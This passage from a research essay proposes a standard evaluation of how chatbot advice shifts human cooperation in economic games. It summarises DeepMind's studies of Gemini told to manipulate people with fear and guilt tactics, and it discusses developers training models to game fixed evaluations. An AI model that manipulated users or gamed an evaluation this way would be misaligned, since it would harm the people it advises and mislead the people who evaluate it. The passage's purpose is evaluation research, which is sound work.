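| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most of the models fell between image score and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

In the simulation, 100 agents repeatedly meet in pairs, and one can give up some of its payoff so that the other gains five times as much. Each agent always helps, never helps, or helps only those with good reputations. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more, and they occasionally make mistakes. Under the shunning rule, any agent that meets one with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, whether or not it helps, so bad reputations spread and fewer agents receive help. Under stern judging, an agent can refuse to help one with a bad reputation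 and keep its own good reputation, so agents that never help gain little.

The percentages in the table apply when everybody shares the same opinion of each person. When agents hold private opinions, stern judging does worst, because two observers who disagree about whether a recipient is good will also disagree about a donor who refused him. Cooperation under Llama 3.3's judgements falls almost to zero when opinions are private. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judgements are close to image score, sustains only moderate cooperation but is much less affected by private opinions.

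The simulation makes the strong assumption that everyone observes every interaction, consults the same AI and fully adopts its opinion. It also assumes that reputations are only good or bad, any two people are equally likely to meet, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. No humans took part, so the percentages show what would happen under the models' rules in these conditions and are not forecasts. If people accepted the AI's view in only a tenth of cases, the population's rule would move a tenth of the way towards the AI's, and the effect on cooperation could be far smaller. The models are also several generations old, and Pires and colleagues found large differences even between versions from the same company.

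When four of the models were told that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image score. That rule works best when opinions are private, but it supports less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when reputations are public. Telling an AI to promote cooperation could therefore reduce it in some communities.

Experimenters could test the weakest assumption directly with a paid helping game in which participants see how others have behaved. A random half of the groups would also see an AI's verdict on each player. The researchers could then measure how often people adopt the verdict, whether they refuse to help players the AI calls bad, and whether cooperation in the group rises or falls over later rounds.

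## Turning the experiments into a standard evaluation

So far, each team studying AI advice and cooperation has chosen its own games, chatbots and comparison groups, so their results are hard to compare. In a standard evaluation, researchers would test every new model with the same experiment. The closest existing example is a set of studies in which Google DeepMind tested one of its models for harmful manipulation.

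### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three subjects, with 10,101 people in total. Participants judged a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two dietary supplements. They gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject.

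About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In one AI arm, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

Participants then decided what to do with bonus money. In the policy studies, they could give up part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to support a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could stake an extra bonus on their investment plan, with a chance to double it and a risk of losing half. In the health studies, they could exchange some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The percentages below come from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the AI.

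| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed more people's minds than the cards did on policy and finance, but it significantly changed what people did with their money only in finance. The finance result is hard to interpret because participants staked the bonus on whatever plan they had settled on, so the conversation may just have made them more confident in their own choice. In the policy studies, participants in the two AI arms donated at almost the same rate. When the two arms are pooled, their donation rate is 2.6 percentage points higher than with the cards (95% confidence interval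 about 0.2 to 4.9), so a small effect on donations is plausible.

These figures compare a one-sided chatbot with one-sided cards, so they don't measure the effect of AI advice against no advice. They also depend on the cards used. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the cards on other subjects. This may partly explain why the AI seemed least effective on health.

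India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed in 5 of 12. But the researchers pooled the card and AI arms for these tests, so the results show that people in different countries change their minds or give up money at different rates. That could be true even if the AI had the same effect everywhere. To find out whether the AI's influence varies, researchers would need to measure the difference between the AI and card arms in each country and compare those differences.

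The researchers also used a language model to count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. These appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two AI arms did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes, which also included signing a petition and strengthening an existing opinion. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's views, though they may not have caused it. A developer that counted manipulative messages without measuring their effect on people could therefore badly misjudge a model's influence.

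These studies largely leave out cooperation. No participant's choice affected another participant, and the only decision that seemed to benefit anyone else was the donation, which was to campaign groups the researchers had invented. If a chatbot made its users less fair to other people, this evaluation would probably miss it.

### What developers and regulators already ask for

Google DeepMind has made this kind of testing part of its safety procedures. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and automated AI research. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps harmful manipulation as a category of misuse. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced that the company was releasing all the materials needed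 to repeat the human studies. Other researchers could adapt those materials for games in which a second person's money is at stake.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, also lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Its examples of suitable methods include "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model improves what people can do, but it doesn't mention economic games or effects on cooperation.

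A chatbot instructed to promote selfishness could fit the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, which concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour. An ordinary chatbot whose advice makes people slightly less generous probably wouldn't, because nobody is using it strategically. That effect could still matter more in total, since far more people use ordinary chatbots.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has also studied personal advice from AI, in work by Luettgau and colleagues, but the study did not measure effects on people other than the user.

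### A protocol for advice and cooperation

The protocol below combines the designs discussed so far, and nobody has run it. It uses the three games from Babin and Chauhan's experiment: the dictator game to measure giving, the two-player public goods game to measure cooperation and the stag hunt to measure coordination. Using all three helps separate changes in players' expectations from changes in their generosity.

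Participants earn their tokens in a short task, because gifts from earned money predicted real donations much better than gifts from a windfall. They then play all three games in random order without advice. Afterward, they play each game again, making a final choice after a conversation or a substitute for one. At the end, participants guess what their partner chose and earn a small payment for accuracy.

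The first choices can also be used to give advised players a partner who chose without advice. In the public goods game and the stag hunt, the experimenter pays each pair according to one player's final choice and the other's first choice, and picks at random whose final choice counts. Both of a player's choices can then cost real money, and the experimenter can truthfully tell advised players that their partner had no advice. In the dictator game, the experimenter picks at random who is the dictator and whether the first or final choice counts.

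Participants are randomly assigned to eight arms.

| Arm | Main comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, chat on another subject | – | The baseline for the other arms |
| Neutral explanation of the payoffs | No advice | The effect of understanding the game |
| Human advice | Undirected AI | Whether the AI differs from a person |
| Undirected AI | No advice | The effect of ordinary use |
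| AI told to promote cooperation | No advice | How far the AI can raise cooperation |
| AI told to promote selfishness | No advice | How far the AI can lower it |
| Older reference model, undirected | Undirected AI | How the new model differs from a fixed one |
| No advice, but partner consulted the AI | No advice | The effect on unadvised partners |

In the last arm, the partner's final choice counts, so what participants learn about the AI is true.

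Several details prevent problems that affected earlier experiments. Both directed chatbots ask for a change of the same size, such as 20 tokens up or down, wherever the first choice leaves room for it. The chatbots in the flood game asked for changes of different sizes, which made their effects hard to compare. The directed chatbots are not allowed to make false claims about the payoffs. The researchers write several versions of each set of instructions.

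Before collecting data, they register one main test, which compares public goods contributions after undirected AI advice with contributions after no advice. They also register which effects they would consider too small to matter.

The reference model should be one whose weights anyone can download, because a company can withdraw or alter a model it hosts. If the same model has a smaller effect on people in 2028 than in 2026, the participants have probably changed, perhaps because they have become used to chatbots. In that case, a smaller effect from a new model would not prove that it is less persuasive.

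### Participants, pay and platforms

With 400 people in each arm, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, even if the first choices added no precision. If the first choices are as informative as in the £97 donation experiment, and asking for them shrinks effects by a fifth, the experiment could detect an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. It would require 3,600 people, with 3,200 across the eight arms and another 400 to give the human advice. Google DeepMind recruited about three times as many.

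The cost depends mainly on time and pay. Suppose a session lasts half an hour, participants earn £9 an hour plus an average bonus of £1.50, and the recruitment platform charges a third on top. Each person then costs £8, and the whole experiment costs £28,800 before staff time. Multiplying the bonuses by ten would raise the total to about £94,000.

Testing each later model would be cheaper, because the neutral explanation and the human advice don't depend on the model. Researchers could run those two arms once a year and the other six for every new model, at £19,200 per model. They shouldn't reuse the no-advice arm from an earlier run, since the people on a recruitment platform change over time. Adding a country would cost about as much as the original experiment.

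Shared software can make the experiments easier to repeat. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a free, open-source platform for live experiments with people and AI, developed mainly at Google DeepMind. Researchers can set up chats, comprehension questions and payments without writing code, and can copy another team's experiment. In 12 months, 88 experimenters used the platform with 9,195 participants. Google DeepMind also ran its manipulation studies on it.

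Experimenters on Deliberate Lab can remove an unresponsive participant and bring in a replacement during a session. This lets the group continue, but in an experiment on advice it could hide a difference in dropout between arms. The standard should therefore require researchers to report every removal.

Another platform, Carrier, hosted the donation experiment. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports that an error in the donation screens let participants enter up to £100, although the prize was £97. Eight people entered £100, and correcting their answers did not change the results. If many teams share a platform, one team's correction helps all of them, but an unnoticed error can affect every result.

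### What a score should report

A useful result needs at least four numbers for each game: the effect of ordinary advice, the effect of advice directed toward cooperation, the effect of advice directed away from it, and the effect on unadvised partners. A single "cooperation score" would hide most of what the experiment measures. The table gives invented results for the public goods game, in which each player has 100 tokens.

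| Measure | Change in contribution | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Default effect | −2 | −5 to 1 |
| AI told to promote cooperation | +6 | 3 to 9 |
| AI told to promote selfishness | −11 | −14 to −8 |
| Unadvised partners | −4 | −7 to −1 |

The intervals assume 400 people per arm, a standard deviation of 35 tokens and first choices as informative as in the donation experiment.

These results don't show that the model's ordinary advice is harmless. If the researchers had registered 3 tokens as the smallest change that matters, the default result would be inconclusive, because the data would still be consistent with a fall of more than 3. The model is clearly better at promoting selfishness than cooperation, since both chatbots recommended changes of the same size. People also contribute less when they know that a partner has consulted the model, an effect that a study of its users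 alone would miss.

Researchers should also convert the changes into money. In this game, a player who contributes 2 fewer tokens gains 0.5 tokens, and the partner loses 1.5.

Alongside the two directed effects, the evaluation should report how often the model followed its instructions. An average fall of 11 tokens could mean that the chatbot always argued for selfishness and moved people by 11, or that it refused in half of the conversations and moved people by 22 in the rest. In the second case, the refusals are the main protection, and someone who got around them could double the effect.

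An evaluation needs to report the default effect alongside the shares of people who raised and lowered their contributions, compared with the same shares in the no-advice arm, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average.

Two models tested in the same run are easy to compare. If they were tested in different runs, researchers can compare how far each differed from the reference model. This comparison assumes that any change in participants affects all models equally. It also needs twice as many people per arm to reach the same precision, because the calculation combines four averages instead of two.

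### Can language models replace the participants?

Recent tests suggest that simulated participants would give unreliable results, although they would make the evaluation almost free. A researcher could instruct thousands of copies of a language model to play the games, give half of them advice and have the results within hours.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared 12 open-weight models with published human results in several games. In a ten-round public goods game with groups of four, eight of the eleven models with usable results contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none matched human contributions by the end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found a similar failure in the Qwen 2.5 family of models. Human contributions fell over ten rounds,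 while the simulated players' contributions stayed flat or rose, whatever the size of the model.

The models also reacted to details that should make no difference. In Bin Tareaf's tests, swapping the order of two options lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested four models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* and found that asking multiple-choice instead of open questions significantly changed the models' choices in about half of the games. Incidental wording could easily produce a larger difference than any plausible effect of advice.

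Some models may be recalling famous experiments rather than responding to the payoffs. Bin Tareaf checked this with a 100-point ultimatum game in which a responder who rejected the other player's offer received 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should refuse any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it. Only one of the 12 models did this, and it was the only one trained specifically for reasoning.

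These tests mostly used small models, and larger ones might do better. But Teo points to studies in which more capable models play closer to the theoretical optimum than people do, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for them.

The match with people was best in single-round games, the only kind in the protocol, but none of these three papers tested whether simulated players respond to advice as people do. Even if only the difference between arms has to be right, a model could get it wrong by contributing a realistic 50 tokens without advice and then accepting every suggestion from a chatbot. Simulated users can also change the advisor's behaviour. In Google DeepMind's policy conversations, when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, 64.5% of its responses to simulated users contained manipulative tactics, compared with 30.3% of its responses to real people.

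Researchers could settle the question by having simulated participants predict the results of several advice experiments before anyone publishes them. Until the predictions prove accurate, simulations are useful for finding faulty instructions and checking that a directed chatbot argues for its assigned side, but not for producing the score.

### New models and training to the test

Companies release new models so often that a human study may have tested one that few people still use. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, shows how quickly results can go out of date. In August 2025, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nearly always tried to persuade users of controversial positions and conspiracy theories when asked. When FAR.AI tested models released over the following months, those from OpenAI and Anthropic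 had improved, while Google's had got worse. FAR.AI could repeat the test quickly because it was automated and measured whether models try to persuade.

A human study doesn't have to take much longer if the design and software are ready. Google DeepMind published its first manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro in the documents released with the model in November 2025, and the full paper followed in March 2026. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The six-arm version of the protocol could fit into that period, because most participants don't have to be online at the same time as anyone else. The developer would have to give researchers access to the model before release.

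Even so, a company may change a chatbot's instructions the week after the human study. Researchers could use cheap automated tests to check whether the chatbot's recommendations change, and repeat the study if they do. The automated tests could not replace the study, because a model's answers in isolation can differ greatly from its advice in conversation.

If the set of games is public and fixed, developers could also train their models to do well on it. A model could learn to recognise the public goods game and recommend contributing, while its advice about real conflicts stays the same. Developers that sign the EU Code agree not to train their models on independent evaluators' test runs without permission, but the rule doesn't stop them from writing their own versions of well-known games and training on those.

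Evaluators can make this kind of training less useful by keeping the structure of the games and changing the numbers and the story. They can also include a game in which contributing makes the pair poorer. Suppose each token put into the two-player fund shrinks to 0.8 tokens before the players split it equally. Each player gets back 0.4, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the partner gains 0.4. A chatbot that still urges people to contribute has probably learned to promote the word "contribute" without considering the consequences of contributing.

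Faking the whole result would be much harder. The score depends on what people do with their money after a conversation, so a developer would have to change the model's real influence on them, at least in situations that resemble the games. The greater danger is that a developer, to improve a published score, produces a chatbot that pushes its users towards generosity.

### Who decides which direction is good?

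More cooperation can harm people outside the group, as when sellers cooperate to raise prices. It can also harm the person who cooperates. A chatbot that persuades a poor user to give money to a richer stranger has made the user more generous, but few people would call that good advice.

A good result is easier to define in some of the three games than in others. In the stag hunt, advice that helps both players cooperate benefits them both. In the public goods game, contributing makes the pair better off at the user's expense. In the dictator game, whether to give depends entirely on the user's values and the recipient's needs. Adding the three results together would treat these cases as the same.

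One possible target is for undirected advice to have no effect on people's choices. This would protect the user's freedom to decide, and no company or government would have to choose how generous people should be. But it treats people's unadvised choices as correct, even when they rest on a mistake. If a user misunderstands the stag hunt and changes their choice after a chatbot explains it, the change is an improvement.

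A better test of advice is whether people still agree with their choice once they understand what it does. After everyone has chosen, researchers could show them the payoffs for both players and the strongest argument on each side, then let them revise their choice once. If people advised by an AI reverse their decisions more often than unadvised people, the advice probably led them away from what they wanted. This check is imperfect, because the explanation is also a kind of advice and some people will stick to a decision out of pride. It also leaves out the partner's views, so the results need to include the partner's earnings too.

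How the chatbot persuades people also matters, whether it advises them to cooperate or to act selfishly. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. By that definition, a chatbot that uses guilt to raise donations is manipulating its users, even if the money goes to an excellent charity. Evaluators should check transcripts for such tactics as carefully in the cooperative arm as in the selfish one.

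Somebody still has to decide how large an effect is acceptable. Under the EU Code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the EU's AI Office. This works poorly for effects on third parties, because a developer has a commercial reason to please its users but no similar reason to protect the people its users deal with. A panel that includes users, charities and people who have been affected by others' selfish choices could set the limits before each test. Researchers would then report how much the advice changed people's choices and who gained or lost money, and the panel would judge whether the change was acceptable.
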